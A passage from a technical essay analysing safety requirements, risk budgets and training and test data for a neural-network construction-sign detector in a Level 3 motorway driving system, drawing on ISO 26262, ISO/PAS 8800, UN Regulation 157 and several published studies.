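| E2 | A few times a year for most drivers | B | None (quality management) |
| E3 | Once a month or more for an average driver | C | A |
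| E4 | On almost every drive | D | B |

With S3 and C3 settled, the choice between ASIL C and ASIL D depends only on exposure, and the evidence for it is debatable. A commuter may pass the same construction site twice a day for a year, while a holiday driver passes only a few sites. The standard lets a team rate exposure by frequency or by duration, with E3 covering situations that take up 1% to 10% of operating time. For the same roads, one team could choose E3 because roadworks account for 5% of motorway driving, and another could choose E4 because nearly every long trip passes some. Counting how often a vehicle enters roadworks suits this hazard better, because the detector has to respond once, at the start of the works.

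*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which governs the approval of cars that keep their lane without supervision, points towards the higher classes. It lists road construction first among the "unplanned events" that require a handover to the driver, and defines these as unknown in advance but "assumed as very likely in happening". This is a legal definition, not a traffic statistic, but a team that chose E2 would have trouble justifying that choice to an approval authority.

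A team can also lower the exposure rating by describing the situation more narrowly. "Roadworks" may be E4, but "roadworks with a lane shift and a vehicle parked beside the old marking" could be E2, which would give ASIL B. ISO 26262 forbids dividing situations so finely that the ASIL drops inappropriately, but the assessor has to decide what counts as inappropriate.

*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* applies the three scales to camera perception in self-driving cars, including traffic-sign recognition. It assigns C3 to perception output that arrives too late, because the driver cannot step in, and C2 to false obstacles, because a driver may recover from them. The three researchers assigned the classes by their own judgement, without accident data or a wider panel of experts, and name this as the key limitation. Most hazard analyses for a new function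 would have the same limitation.

Choosing ASIL D over ASIL C brings stricter methods for the tracking software and the handover logic. For the network, however, ISO/PAS 8800 does not grade its methods by ASIL, according to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*. An ASIL also does not include an error rate for a trained component, since the failure targets in ISO 26262 apply only to hardware, so the team has to find that rate another way.

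### The requirements for a stop-sign detector

Hawkins goes further than the standards by giving such numbers for stop signs. The permitted probability of missing any one sign is the number of stop signs the car may miss in 1,000 miles divided by the number it will pass in that distance. The system architect then decides in how many camera frames the detector must find a sign for the car to respond safely. The car's top speed and its worst braking performance on a bad road determine how far away the detector must find the sign.

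The detector must therefore report a stop sign on the car's planned path, in the correct place, in 95% of frames where the sign is within 80 metres. Two further requirements limit false detections and limit position error to 1.2 metres. Hawkins then combines the three requirements into one target for the network, a mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90.

The order of the steps is sound, but the example doesn't give the number of permitted misses or the number of expected signs, so readers can't check whether the 95% figure follows from them. A team that reuses the figure for construction signs therefore can't justify it from the example. Each of the later translations also has weaknesses.

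### One false sign every 3.3 seconds

Where there is no stop sign on the planned path, Hawkins requires that the detector "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". This most likely means that the detector must report no stop sign in more than 99% of the frames without one. Read literally, the requirement permits false reports in up to 99% of those frames, which cannot be the intention. An engineer might also take the 99% as the network's confidence score, in which case the requirement would ban false reports made with more than 99% confidence but allow those made with 98%.

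Even on this reading, the detector may report a false sign in 1% of frames. At 30 frames per second, that is 1,080 false detections an hour. How many reach the driving decision depends on the tracking software and on how the errors cluster. Suppose the tracker accepts a sign only after detections in at least 6 of 12 successive frames. If false detections occurred independently, this would happen less than once in 10,000 hours. But when the network mistakes an advertising board for a sign, it does so in frame after frame. If every false detection came from such boards, and each board stayed in view for 66 frames, the same 1% would produce 16 false signs an hour.

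Hawkins notes that the analysis can account for other vehicle systems, for example by using the car's GPS location to estimate how likely a stop sign is there. This check is less useful for roadworks, which come and go faster than most maps are updated. A clearer requirement for a construction-sign detector would limit how many non-existent roadworks the tracker reports per hour of driving.

### Metres on the road and overlap in the image

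Hawkins states the position limit in metres but tests the network by bounding-box overlap (IoU), so the team has to show that the two measures agree. Simple geometry indicates how far that is possible.

If a predicted box is the right size for a sign 0.9 metres wide but sits too far to one side, the IoU falls to 0.5 when the box is off by a third of its width, or 0.3 metres at the sign. At 1.2 metres, the two boxes no longer touch. The usual IoU threshold of 0.5 is therefore stricter than the safety requirement for sideways error.

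The IoU threshold is far too lenient for position along the road. If the software estimates distance from the apparent size of the sign, a box that is 10% too wide and too high makes the sign seem closer than it is. The IoU is 1/1.21 = 0.83, which passes even a strict threshold of 0.75. Yet the software would place a sign 80 metres away at 73 metres, an error about six times the 1.2-metre limit. To stay within that limit, it would have to measure the sign's size to within about 1.5%, or a third of a pixel for a sign 22 pixels wide.

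For construction signs, the sideways error matters more because it can make the car confuse a sign for its own carriageway with one for the exit beside it. The lengthwise error matters if the car uses the sign's position to time the handover. The team can test for either error in metres after tracking, when the software has combined several frames and perhaps data from other sensors, so the team no longer needs IoU as an intermediate measure.

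### What an mAP of 0.90 permits

Hawkins warns that a composite score is safe to use only if the team understands how the individual measures contribute to it. In the simplest version of average precision, for example, a missed sign counts as 0 in the average and a detected sign as at most 1, so the score cannot exceed recall. A score of 0.90 therefore guarantees only that recall is at least 90% at the lowest confidence cut-off.

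A detector that finds 90 of 100 signs and never reports a false one has an average precision of exactly 0.90. It meets the requirement for the network but misses 10% of the signs, twice what the higher-level requirement allows. The threshold of 0.90 therefore does not imply detection in 95% of frames, and a team relying on average precision alone would need a threshold of at least 0.95.

Even an average precision of 0.95 would not be enough, because this metric depends on the order of the confidence scores, not their size. Suppose a detector ranks 95 of 100 signs above every false report but gives only 60 of them a confidence above 0.5. Its average precision is at least 0.95, but a car that ignores boxes below 0.5 would miss 40 of the 100 signs.

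Mean average precision (mAP) can also hide poor performance on stop signs. Hawkins sets the threshold for stop signs specifically, but engineers usually calculate mAP over all classes, and the example's image collection has 43. If the detector scored 0.93 on 42 classes and never found a sign of the remaining class, its mAP would still be about 0.91.

During development, before anyone has chosen the cut-off, mAP is a reasonable way to rank candidate networks. But the safety requirement should specify the recall and the false reports for construction signs at the cut-off the car will use.

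### Missed frames and missed signs

The 95% requirement applies to individual frames, but the car enters the roadworks only if the detector misses the sign in every frame. At 130 km/h the car covers 80 metres in 2.2 seconds, during which the camera takes about 66 frames. If the detector missed the sign in each frame independently with a probability of 5%, the probability of missing it in all 66 would be 0.05⁶⁶, or about 10⁻⁸⁶, which is so small that no car would ever overlook a sign in this way.

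The outcome is different if the errors are fully correlated. A sign covered in mud looks much the same in every frame, so a detector that misses it in the first frame will probably miss it in the last. If 5% of signs are like this, and the detector misses them in every frame but always finds the others, it detects signs in 95% of frames and misses one sign in 20 entirely.

The rate of missed signs can be higher than one in 20, because a tracker usually needs more than one detection before it accepts a sign. Suppose it requires detections in at least half of the frames. If the detector lost slightly more than half of the frames for nearly one sign in ten and none for the others, it would still reach 95% overall, but the tracker would reject almost 10% of the signs. A per-frame detection rate of 95% is therefore compatible with any rate of missed signs from practically zero to about 10%, depending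 on how the misses are distributed.

The average also doesn't show when the detector finds each sign. Five per cent of 80 metres is 4 metres, and misses would hardly matter if they all fell at the far end. But the requirement also allows a few signs to go undetected until the car has almost reached them, while most signs are missed only at the far end. A team can avoid both problems by counting each physical sign once and treating it as detected only if the tracker confirmed it early enough.

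### From a safety objective to a miss rate per image

In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) of NASA's Ames Research Center provides the calculation missing from the stop-sign case, using an aviation system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign. Pai starts from a safety assessment that allows the sign detector to fail in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. The aircraft moves at up to 15.4 metres per second, and the detector has to find the sign from up to 85 metres away. The detector processes 12 images in the time available, and the software confirms the sign if at least 6 of them contain a detection.

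Seven misses are therefore enough to suppress the warning. If p is the probability of missing the sign in one image, and the images are independent, the probability of suppressing it is

P = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. P reaches the limit of 2 in 10,000 when p is about 12.4%. Pai rounds this down and requires a miss rate of at most 10% per image, for which the formula gives 5 in 100,000. A fairly mediocre detector would thus satisfy a demanding objective.

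The result is sensitive to the method. An earlier study of the same system used the Poisson distribution instead and got a permitted miss rate of 19% with a threshold of five detections. With those values, the formula above gives 4 in 10,000, twice the limit.

It is even more sensitive to the assumption of independence, which Pai acknowledges does not hold. Successive images show almost the same scene, and a trained network always gives the same answer to the same input. Pai argues that the assumption is acceptable because it serves only to set the requirements, which the team must later verify on real image sequences.

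This defence works only if the team tests the whole chain per sign. If the misses are fully correlated, a detector with a miss rate of 10% per image overlooks 10% of the signs, which is 500 times the limit. Meeting the per-image requirement then does not show that the detector meets the objective from which Pai derived it. The per-image figure is useful to the people training the network as a target they can measure every day, but the safety argument has to be based on the miss rate per sign.

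### Eighty metres and the takeover time

The distance in the stop-sign requirement also needs recalculating. Hawkins chose 80 metres so that a car could stop comfortably at a sign. On a motorway at 130 km/h, a car braking hard, at 7 m/s², would need 93 metres to stop, even with no reaction delay. If it began to brake 80 metres before the sign, it would still be travelling at about 49 km/h when it reached the sign.

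Normally the driving function should hand over to the driver rather than brake like this, and a handover takes longer. Under the United Nations regulation, the system issues a transition demand and continues to drive until the driver takes control. If the driver does not respond, the system performs a minimum risk manoeuvre, which for a motorway pilot usually means slowing down and stopping as safely as it can. The commonly cited time before this manoeuvre begins is 10 seconds, in which a car at 130 km/h covers 361 metres.

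Detection at 80 metres is therefore enough only if the sign stands at least 281 metres ahead of the first lane shift. If the driver does not respond and the car brakes at a moderate 4 m/s², it needs another 163 metres to stop, so the sign would have to stand 444 metres ahead. Warning signs on motorways often stand that far ahead, but the team now depends on the detector finding the first sign in the series. If it misses that sign and finds the next one, the car may have too little road left. The team can ask for a longer detection range, lower the maximum speed, or restrict the ODD to roads where the authorities place the signs early enough.

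These distances grew when the regulation changed. According to RDW's *ALKS*, a page by the Dutch vehicle authority, the original version allowed automated driving at up to 60 km/h in a single lane, and the current series allows 130 km/h and lane changes. At 60 km/h, the car covers only 167 metres in 10 seconds. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 157*, from a database of vehicle regulations, lists an April 2025 proposal for a fourth supplement to the current series. It also records that in January 2026 a United Nations working party discussed amendments to this and ten other regulations for automated driving. A team should take the takeover time from the version under which it seeks approval.

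The regulation also requires the car to be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane at any speed up to its maximum operating speed. A car that misses the sign should therefore still avoid the parked works vehicle. This makes a crash less likely, but it does not help when a lane bends away from its old marking and nothing is standing in it.

### The risk budget in BMW's framework

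Every calculation so far has taken the permitted rate of missed signs as given. ISO/PAS 8800 does the same, and *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* criticizes it for this. ISO 21448 recommends deriving the rate from the acceptable risk of the whole vehicle but doesn't explain how.

The gap did little harm in driver assistance. The driver catches most errors, so the permitted failure rate is high enough to test on complete cars. The paper gives the example of one lane-keeping failure in 1,000 hours. At Level 3, where the driver is allowed to look away, the permitted rates are so low that a manufacturer would need a large fleet and many years to demonstrate them through road testing alone.

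Moritz Werling of BMW and three colleagues from outside the company describe the method they used for BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. They first require the system to cause fewer injuries per hour than human drivers do at each level of severity, with an extra safety factor. In their example, human drivers cause 140 severe and 10 fatal injuries in a billion hours, so the limit for the two together is 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour before the safety factor is applied. The paper makes clear that these injury figures are invented for illustration, and so are the numbers that follow.

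The engineers then give each hazardous scenario a share of this budget. For a situation that demands a brief reaction, they calculate

injury rate = scenario rate × P(wrong behaviour) × P(collision) × P(injury)

where each probability assumes that the preceding event has occurred. Their main example is a vehicle that has stopped between two lanes because of congested traffic and partly blocks the car's lane. The scenario occurs once in 50 hours, a collision is certain if the car does not react, and one collision in ten is fatal. With a budget of one death in a billion hours, the permitted probability of not reacting is

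10⁻⁹ / (0.02 × 1 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷

or one failure in two million encounters.

Not every scenario leads to such a requirement. In the paper's calculation, a tree falling directly in front of the car would cause so few severe injuries that the manufacturer can accept the risk without any countermeasure. If the required rate looks unattainable, the team can change the product instead, for example by leaving out automatic lane changes. The paper's example function also excludes construction sites by handing control to the driver before the car reaches them, but the car must still recognise them reliably to do so.

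### Checking the design against the budget

A single sensor is unlikely to achieve a failure rate of one in two million. BMW's engineers divide the task among camera, radar and lidar, and the car brakes when at least two of the three detect the obstacle. Each sensor may then fail far more often than the whole system. In the example, the three sensors miss the obstacle 0, 1 and 2 times in 1,000 trials. To avoid concluding that the first sensor never fails, the engineers estimate each probability as (misses + 1) / (trials + 2), which gives 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two miss the obstacle is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, which is much lower than for any single sensor but still 22 times the permitted value.

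The sensors' failures are also correlated, since radar and lidar can both have difficulty separating a stationary object from the background. Rain both shortens the detection distance and lengthens the braking distance, so a calculation that treats the two as independent underestimates the risk. The engineers therefore draw up a network of causes and effects for each scenario and estimate every link from fleet data, accident statistics or closed-track tests.

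Varying several conditions at once helps show which ones matter. In an example with simulated data, 100 trials that changed one factor at a time identified two factors that affected detection distance. A set of 96 trials covering all combinations of four factors identified a third, along with an interaction that changing one factor at a time could not have revealed. Dirt on a construction sign and low sun could interact in the same way, causing a serious problem only when they occur together.

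The framework measures detection distance in metres, whereas Hawkins counts frames. This avoids treating a slightly late detection as a missed one, since late braking can still reduce the collision speed. A simulation then runs the scenario 100,000 times with randomly drawn speeds, distances and sensor errors, and calculates the injuries.

The design in the worked example fails because the simulation yields 1.12 × 10⁻⁶ severe or fatal injuries per hour, about seven times the limit for all scenarios together. In the simulation, the car's speed affects the risk most, and more precise braking control would reduce it little. The engineers reject a lower top speed because customers could then rarely use the function. They also keep the short delay that filters out false detections, since removing it would cause needless braking. Instead, they cap how much faster the car may drive than the traffic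 in the neighbouring lanes, at a value that keeps the design within the budget.

This is a more convincing way to set a target than the stop-sign example, because a reviewer can question every number in it. However, the paper acknowledges that no method can guarantee a complete list of hazardous scenarios. The calculation also covers only performance weaknesses, and BMW still relies on the development methods of ISO 26262 for ordinary software faults. The practical experience comes from a system that drives slowly in traffic jams, and one that drives at 130 km/h would need new data for almost every link in the calculation.

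### A target for the construction sign

The same formula can give the sign detector a provisional target. Assume that the car enters roadworks once in 10 hours of driving, that one missed entry in 100 ends in a collision, and that one such collision in ten is fatal. With the budget of one death in a billion hours, the car may overlook

10⁻⁹ / (0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1) = 10⁻⁵

of the entries, or one in 100,000. The least certain of these inputs is the share of missed entries that end in a collision. If it were one in ten, the target would be one in a million.

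ASIL and error rate are only loosely connected, as a comparison with the vehicle stopped between lanes shows. At 400 hours of use a year, the car meets such a vehicle eight times, which gives E2 and, as the paper confirms, ASIL B. It enters roadworks 40 times, which gives E3 and ASIL C. Yet the stopped vehicle, which has the lower ASIL, has an error-rate target 20 times as strict. This is because controllability under ISO 26262 counts only what drivers and other road users can do, so the ASIL for missed signs is no lower even though most of them end without a collision for other reasons. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* proposes that a revised standard link each ASIL to a range of failure probabilities, as the general industrial standard IEC 61508 does for its levels.

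The network in the Fraunhofer IKS example missed 2% of the construction signs shown to it, 2,000 times the provisional target. Retraining alone is unlikely to close a gap of that size. But roadworks usually have more than one sign. If the detector missed each of three signs independently with a probability of 2%, it would miss all three in only 8 of a million entries to roadworks, just inside the target. The misses may not be independent, though, because a lorry in the next lane can hide all three signs.

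## What the training and test images must contain

The people who collect and label the training images decide what counts as a construction sign, sometimes without realising it, whereas a programmer would have to write the definition down. If a labeller draws a box around a sign that road workers have taped over, the network learns to report taped-over signs. If a colleague leaves the next one unmarked, the network learns something between reporting such signs and ignoring them.

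Any written description of the ODD remains coarse, so Abrecht and colleagues suggest recording in many real situations rather than on a test track or in simulation. Real roads add random variation that nobody thought to specify. However, a gap in 50,000 images is much harder to see than a gap in a written specification.

### The dataset rules in ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to define a dataset lifecycle, from stating what the data must contain to keeping it up to date after release. The developers must look for insufficiencies in the data, find their causes and judge whether each one could lead to a violation of a safety requirement. For each one that could, they write a dataset requirement to prevent or mitigate it. Every dataset requirement must trace to an AI safety requirement, so an assessor can check why the team wants 500 night images and not 5,000.

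Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, list nine properties for the team to check: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality (whether the data are still current), traceability and verifiability. They also apply four established safety analysis methods to data. In one of these, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), engineers use guide words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to help them think of deviations. For construction signs, a HAZOP might produce the following.

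| Guide word | Deviation in the data | Possible effect on the road | Dataset requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No construction signs at night | The detector misses night-time roadworks | A minimum number of signs photographed at night |
| Less | Few signs in the far part of the detection range | The handover to the driver starts too late | A minimum number of signs for each distance band |
| Wrong | Labellers class some construction signs as general danger warnings | The driving function stays on | A second person checks every label of both classes |

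Meeting the paper's sample requirements could easily become a formality. One requirement is for at least 10,000 images, all annotated, and 10,000 annotated pictures of a single street would meet it. Reviewers are supposed to confirm that 10,000 images are enough to represent the ODD, but the case study gives no calculation they could use.

### The five data requirements for the stop-sign detector

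Hawkins sorts data requirements under four criteria and gives five examples, each with a check.

| Criterion | Requirement | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The images represent what the vehicle's own camera records | Another camera took them, but its performance is comparable and its resolution identical |
| Relevance | All signs in the images are signs found on UK roads | The images come from Germany, so the developers removed those with signs that do not apply in the UK |
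| Accuracy | Each box encloses the whole sign, including any hidden part | Labellers received training, and reviewers checked random samples |
| Balance | Every sign in the UK regulations has the same number of samples | The developers merged rare wildlife warnings into one class and left out surplus speed-limit signs |
| Completeness | Samples exist for each viable combination of weather, light and sign condition | The developers found too few images with heavy rain and added synthetic ones |

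The camera check is weaker than the requirement because it covers only performance and resolution, while a footnote explains that the images should also reflect where the camera sits on the vehicle. Abrecht and colleagues add that different normalisation or post-processing can shift the data. A team could test whether these differences affect the detector by mounting both cameras on one car and comparing the detector's results on the same signs.

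Deleting German signs leaves only British signs in the images, but some British signs could still be missing. The balance requirement would prevent this because it calls for equal numbers of every sign in the UK regulations. However, those regulations define far more signs than the 43 classes in the collection, and deleting and merging leave even fewer classes. The data therefore do not meet the balance requirement as written.

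Construction signs need their own class because the driving function must hand over control when one is detected. Wildlife warnings can be merged if the car responds to deer and cattle in the same way. *Traffic Signs Detection and Recognition System using Deep Learning* (2020) reduced 43 classes to four (prohibitory, mandatory, danger and stop) because many of them had fewer than 20 examples. Under that scheme, a construction sign is labelled only as a danger sign, so the label cannot be used to trigger the handover.

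### The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark

Hawkins does not name the source of the "approximately 52,000 images with 43 classes". The description closely matches the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a public collection. *Man vs. Computer*, by Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, reports that it has 51,840 images in 43 classes. The match is not conclusive, because Hawkins also describes staff labelling images, which users of the benchmark would not need to do.

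If the example does use the benchmark, the cropped images are a serious problem. Each image shows one sign with a margin of about 10%, so the official page, Institut für Neuroinformatik's *GTSRB dataset*, describes the task as classification, not detection.

The crops contain no empty scenes, so they can't be used to measure how often the detector reports a sign that isn't there. They also barely test whether it locates signs correctly. For a sign at least 50 pixels wide, a program that always drew its box around the entire image would score an IoU of about 1/1.2² = 0.69, above the usual threshold of 0.5. The haze test in Hawkins's example uses *DeepCert* (2021), which is also a method for image classifiers.

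Stallkamp and colleagues filmed about ten hours of daytime driving in March, October and November 2010 and labelled 2,416 physical signs in 70 classes. They discarded every sign with fewer than 30 images and every class with fewer than nine signs. At 25 frames a second, 30 images take about 1.2 seconds to record, so the first rule removed signs that were in view only briefly, for example when they appeared from behind a lorry. The filtering also removed 27 of the rarer classes. A safety test most needs these brief and rare signs, although discarding them was sensible for a competition between algorithms.

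A detector needs full frames for training and testing. Institut für Neuroinformatik's *The German Traffic Sign Detection Benchmark* provides only 900, with up to six signs each. *The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset for Detection and Classification* (2019) is far larger and covers many countries. It contains 257,543 boxes around signs, but only about a third have one of its 313 class labels.

### 74,304 combinations and 52,000 images

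Simple counting shows how demanding the completeness requirement is. Hawkins lists rain, fog and glare angle with four levels each, and ambient light, obscuration and damage with three each. That makes

4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728

combinations. Since the samples should represent them for all classes, the total for 43 classes is 74,304. The developers set aside a fifth of their images for internal testing, which leaves about 41,600. Even if no two of these showed the same combination, 44% of the combinations would have no image. The real figure must be much higher because most photographs show undamaged signs in ordinary daylight. A third of the combinations call for dark surroundings, and the German benchmark contains no night driving at all.

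Hawkins asks only for "viable" combinations, so a team can exclude impossible ones. If it decides that glare cannot occur in the heaviest rain or the densest fog, 1,161 combinations remain. Pairing each with every class gives 49,923, which is still about one for every image in the collection. It would be a mistake to reduce the total to 39,474 by also excluding glare in the dark, because oncoming headlights and the floodlights of a night-time work crew cause it.

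Another option, common in software testing, is to cover every pair of settings instead of every combination. The six features have 183 pairs of levels and 847 triples. Each image covers 15 pairs, so a few dozen well-chosen images per class could cover all 183. But one image per pair is weak evidence that a trained network works, and covering only pairs can miss the worst cases. On the advice of experts, Hawkins's team added verification images that combined three features: obscured signs, fog and low light. Covering every triple, with many images for each, is therefore a more defensible minimum.

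A team could also justify having few images of a condition because it is rare, but only if the condition occurs less often than the permitted miss rate. All the conditions excused in this way must together also occur less often than that rate. Suppose one roadworks entry in 1,000 took place in a certain combination of conditions, and the detector missed half of those signs. This alone would cause 5 misses in 10,000 entries, which is 50 times the provisional target of one in 100,000.

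The safest way to shorten the list is to restrict the ODD. Excluding the highest levels of rain and fog leaves 972 combinations. The car then has to detect when the weather exceeds the limit, but the team no longer needs thousands of photographs of barely visible signs.

### Synthetic rain, fog and glare

Hawkins's developers filled the gaps with computer-made images. They used simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for glare and rain, and inspected random samples of the generated images. Using such images for training is easy to defend, because artificial rain only has to help the network find more signs in real rain, even if the drops don't look lifelike. But using them in a test requires evidence that artificial rain causes the same errors as real rain.

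*DeepCert* simulates haze by fading the whole image uniformly into a single solid colour, but real fog removes more contrast from distant objects than from near ones. The share of contrast that survives over *d* metres is e^(−βd), where β describes the density of the fog. With β = 0.03, which corresponds to a visibility of roughly 100 metres, a sign 20 metres away keeps 55% of its contrast and a sign 80 metres away keeps only 9%. A uniform haze that halved the contrast everywhere would make the distant sign far too easy to find. Uniform haze is therefore a fair approximation for a cropped picture of one sign, but not for a full frame.

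Generative AI has different weaknesses. It may produce convincing streaks of rain but leave out the spray from lorries or the drops on the windscreen. It may also alter the sign so that it no longer matches its label. People checking samples will notice a garbled pictogram, but they cannot tell whether the fine structure of the image, to which a network may respond, is realistic. If the same generator supplies both training and test images, the network may score well only because it has learned patterns peculiar to that generator's images.

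Abbaspour and colleagues propose adding simulated scenes with hazardous shadows to the test set and regard the results as objective evidence. The results can count as such only if the team has compared the simulation with reality. For example, it could run the detector on real and synthetic images of moderate rain, which is easy to photograph, and check whether the miss rates agree. Agreement would lend some support to using synthetic images of heavy rain, though the team would still be extrapolating from moderate rain.

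In *ROADWork Dataset*, a study of American roadworks, Ghosh, Tamburo and colleagues (2024) made synthetic training images by cutting signs out of some photographs and pasting them into others. Average precision for the individual types of temporary sign rose from 17.6% to 25.0%, but for small signs it slipped from 11.3% to 11.0%. Small signs in the image are mostly distant ones, which the car must detect to have enough time to hand over control.

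### Balanced training data and realistic test data

Hawkins wants equal numbers of each sign in the training data because networks learn rare signs poorly if common ones dominate. The verification data should not be balanced in the same way, because the permitted miss rate refers to real roads, where conditions are not equally common.

A detector's miss rate in a test can differ greatly from its miss rate on the road if the test has a different share of foggy images. Suppose a detector misses 1% of signs in clear air and 20% in fog, and 2% of signs on the road are in fog. Its miss rate on the road is 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 20% ≈ 1.4%. In a test with equal numbers of clear and foggy images, the same detector misses 10.5%.

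Precision is even more sensitive, because most frames on a real drive contain no construction sign. Suppose a detector finds the sign in 95% of the frames that contain one and reports a false sign in one of every 1,000 other frames. Its precision is 99.9% if half of the test images contain a sign, but 49% if only one in 1,000 does.

Both the training and test sets must include images without roadworks. Wullrich, Steinke and Goehring (2026), in *Deep Neural Network Based Roadwork Detection for Autonomous Driving*, ran an early version of their network on about 20 hours of recorded drives. They reviewed some 100,000 frames in which it had reported something and picked out more than 3,200 problematic ones. Adding these as "background" raised the share of images without roadworks from 10% to over 60%. False reports fell by more than 80% and misses by a quarter.

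Hawkins's verification data are neither balanced nor realistic because the team deliberately added extreme conditions. This makes the test good at exposing weaknesses, but its overall score is a poor guide to the error rate on the road. A team can expose weaknesses and estimate the road error rate from one collection if it reports the miss rate separately for each condition and then weights those rates by how often each condition occurs, as in the fog example. That requires enough test images in every condition and reliable figures on how common the conditions are.

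### Missing labels

Little has been published on label errors in traffic-sign data. The official page of the German benchmark mentions only that some image sizes in the annotations were off by one pixel until January 2011. The closest evidence comes from other driving data, and it gives reason for concern.

In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had people re-annotate four widely used image collections, with at least 11 annotators judging each object. The number of annotated objects rose by 60% in KITTI, a German driving dataset, partly because the original annotators had deliberately ignored some areas. It rose by only 5% in Cityscapes, another set of street scenes. Missing boxes were the most common error in all four collections, ahead of badly placed boxes, while wrong class labels were rare.

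Many of the missing objects were small. When Penquitt and colleagues counted only objects at least 40 pixels high on which annotators largely agreed, the number of missing boxes in KITTI dropped from 22,710 to 961. Small objects still matter for a sign detector, because a construction sign 80 metres away may be only about 22 pixels wide.

An unlabelled sign in a training image teaches the network to treat that sign as background. In a test image, if the detector misses an unlabelled sign, the miss is not counted, and if it finds the sign, the detection is counted as a false positive. Suppose 1,000 signs are visible in the test images and labellers overlook the 100 hardest. If the detector finds 880 of the 900 labelled signs and 50 of the unlabelled ones, its measured recall is 98%, but its true recall is 93%.

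Hawkins's check would not reveal this. Reviewers who sample existing boxes can find badly drawn ones, but they must search whole images to find missing ones. Software helps only partly. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) found that at least 18% of KITTI's pedestrian annotations were missing or inaccurate, and that up to 66% of the errors escaped automated detection. It also warns that careless correction can introduce more errors than it removes. A dataset requirement for construction signs should therefore set a maximum share of unlabelled signs, with a separate limit for distant ones.

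### What labellers should do with construction signs

Construction signs are temporary and often mounted on low portable stands, where they tilt, fall over or are hidden behind parked machinery. Images of permanent signs, such as stop signs, will show few of these situations. *Deep Learning for Large-Scale Traffic-Sign Detection and Recognition* (2019), for example, uses 6,957 images that surveyors took in daylight, avoiding bad weather, for an inventory of road signs.

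Sign designs also differ between countries. Germany and the UK warn of roadworks with a red-bordered triangle, while the United States uses an orange diamond. Even close neighbours have some different signs. *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany* (2021) had to synthesise or replace signs that have no German counterpart. Other roadwork equipment varies within a single country. Ghosh and colleagues trained a detector on one American city and used a specialised method to adapt it to others. For vertical panels, its average precision was still 20.7 percentage points lower than that of a detector trained on all the cities.

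Construction signs sometimes remain after the workers have left. The detector should still report them, even though the resulting handover is unnecessary. Labellers should box these signs like any other and record separately whether work is in progress, as Ghosh and colleagues did. About 80% of their images show active work zones. If labellers left abandoned signs unboxed, the network would have to learn a distinction that is often invisible in the image, and it would probably miss valid signs as well.

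Signs that workers have crossed out or taped over need their own class. Treating them as valid causes needless handovers, but treating them as background is worse, because the network may learn to ignore signs with a stripe across them and then miss valid signs that are partly covered by a branch or a streak of mud.

Lane markings can also contradict a sign, for instance when old lines remain visible after the works have ended. The sign's label stays the same because the conflict concerns the driving decision. To test that decision, the team needs sequences of full frames showing both the sign and the markings.

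If the sign is missing, the car has to recognise the roadworks from cones, barriers, panels or machines. Sign images will not help with this, so it needs a separate requirement and separate data.

### Public roadwork datasets

Three recent datasets cover such objects. Ghosh and colleagues collected theirs in the United States, and Wullrich and colleagues recorded theirs on test drives in Berlin. The third, a project with Fraunhofer's transport institute, combines data from several types of sensor with simulated scenes (Yan, Xin and colleagues, 2025, *Framework and Multi-modal Dataset for Roadwork Zone Detection and Geo-localization*).

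| Dataset | Contents | Limits for a motorway construction-sign detector |
|---|---|---|
| ROADWork (Ghosh and colleagues) | 7,416 images from 18 US cities; 15 types of object; 8,242 temporary signs with 62 graphics and 360 texts | American signs; almost no night or bad weather |
| Berlin test drives (Wullrich and colleagues) | 2,000 images with over 10,500 barriers, cones and vertical panels | No warning signs; only 89 cones |
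| Roadwork Zone Detection and Geo-localization (Yan and colleagues) | Real and simulated data from several sensors, with object positions | Built for locating roadwork zones, not for naming signs |

How researchers find their images affects which objects the dataset contains. Ghosh and colleagues took about two-thirds of their images from existing videos, using software that included a cone detector to pick out candidates. Wullrich and colleagues adapted this dataset for Germany and found that cones made up 68% of the objects they kept, which they attribute to the cone detector. German road crews rarely use cones for planned works, so a network trained mainly on these American images could come to rely on cones, which most German roadworks lack.

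On real data, Yan and colleagues' system found 90% of the objects to within one metre, and 57% of its reports were correct. On simulated data, it found 81%, and 62% of its reports were correct. The scenes differ, so these gaps cannot be attributed to simulation alone, but a team that had tested only in simulation would have underestimated the first figure for real data and overestimated the second.

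None of the three could serve as the main evidence for the highway pilot, so its developers would have to collect motorway images themselves, which takes a great deal of driving. Ghosh and colleagues searched two large general driving datasets and found work zones in 0.4% of the images in one and 2.3% in the other. At 0.4%, a team would have to search 2.5 million images to find 10,000 that show roadworks, and only some of those would contain a construction sign.

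## How much a measured recall of 98% proves

The Fraunhofer IKS network recognised 470 of 480 construction signs, or 98%. That is its exact recall on those 480 images, but a safety argument needs its recall on signs it has not seen yet. Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, calculated that a cautious engineer should put this at 94% at most. Readers can reproduce most of their arithmetic from the published counts. But the 480 images show only about 16 different signs, which lowers the figure much further than anything in the calculation.

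### The network and the test

Herd and Burton trained a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image classifier, on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark for 38 passes through the data. The learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each adjustment, started at 0.001 and fell by half every 20 passes.

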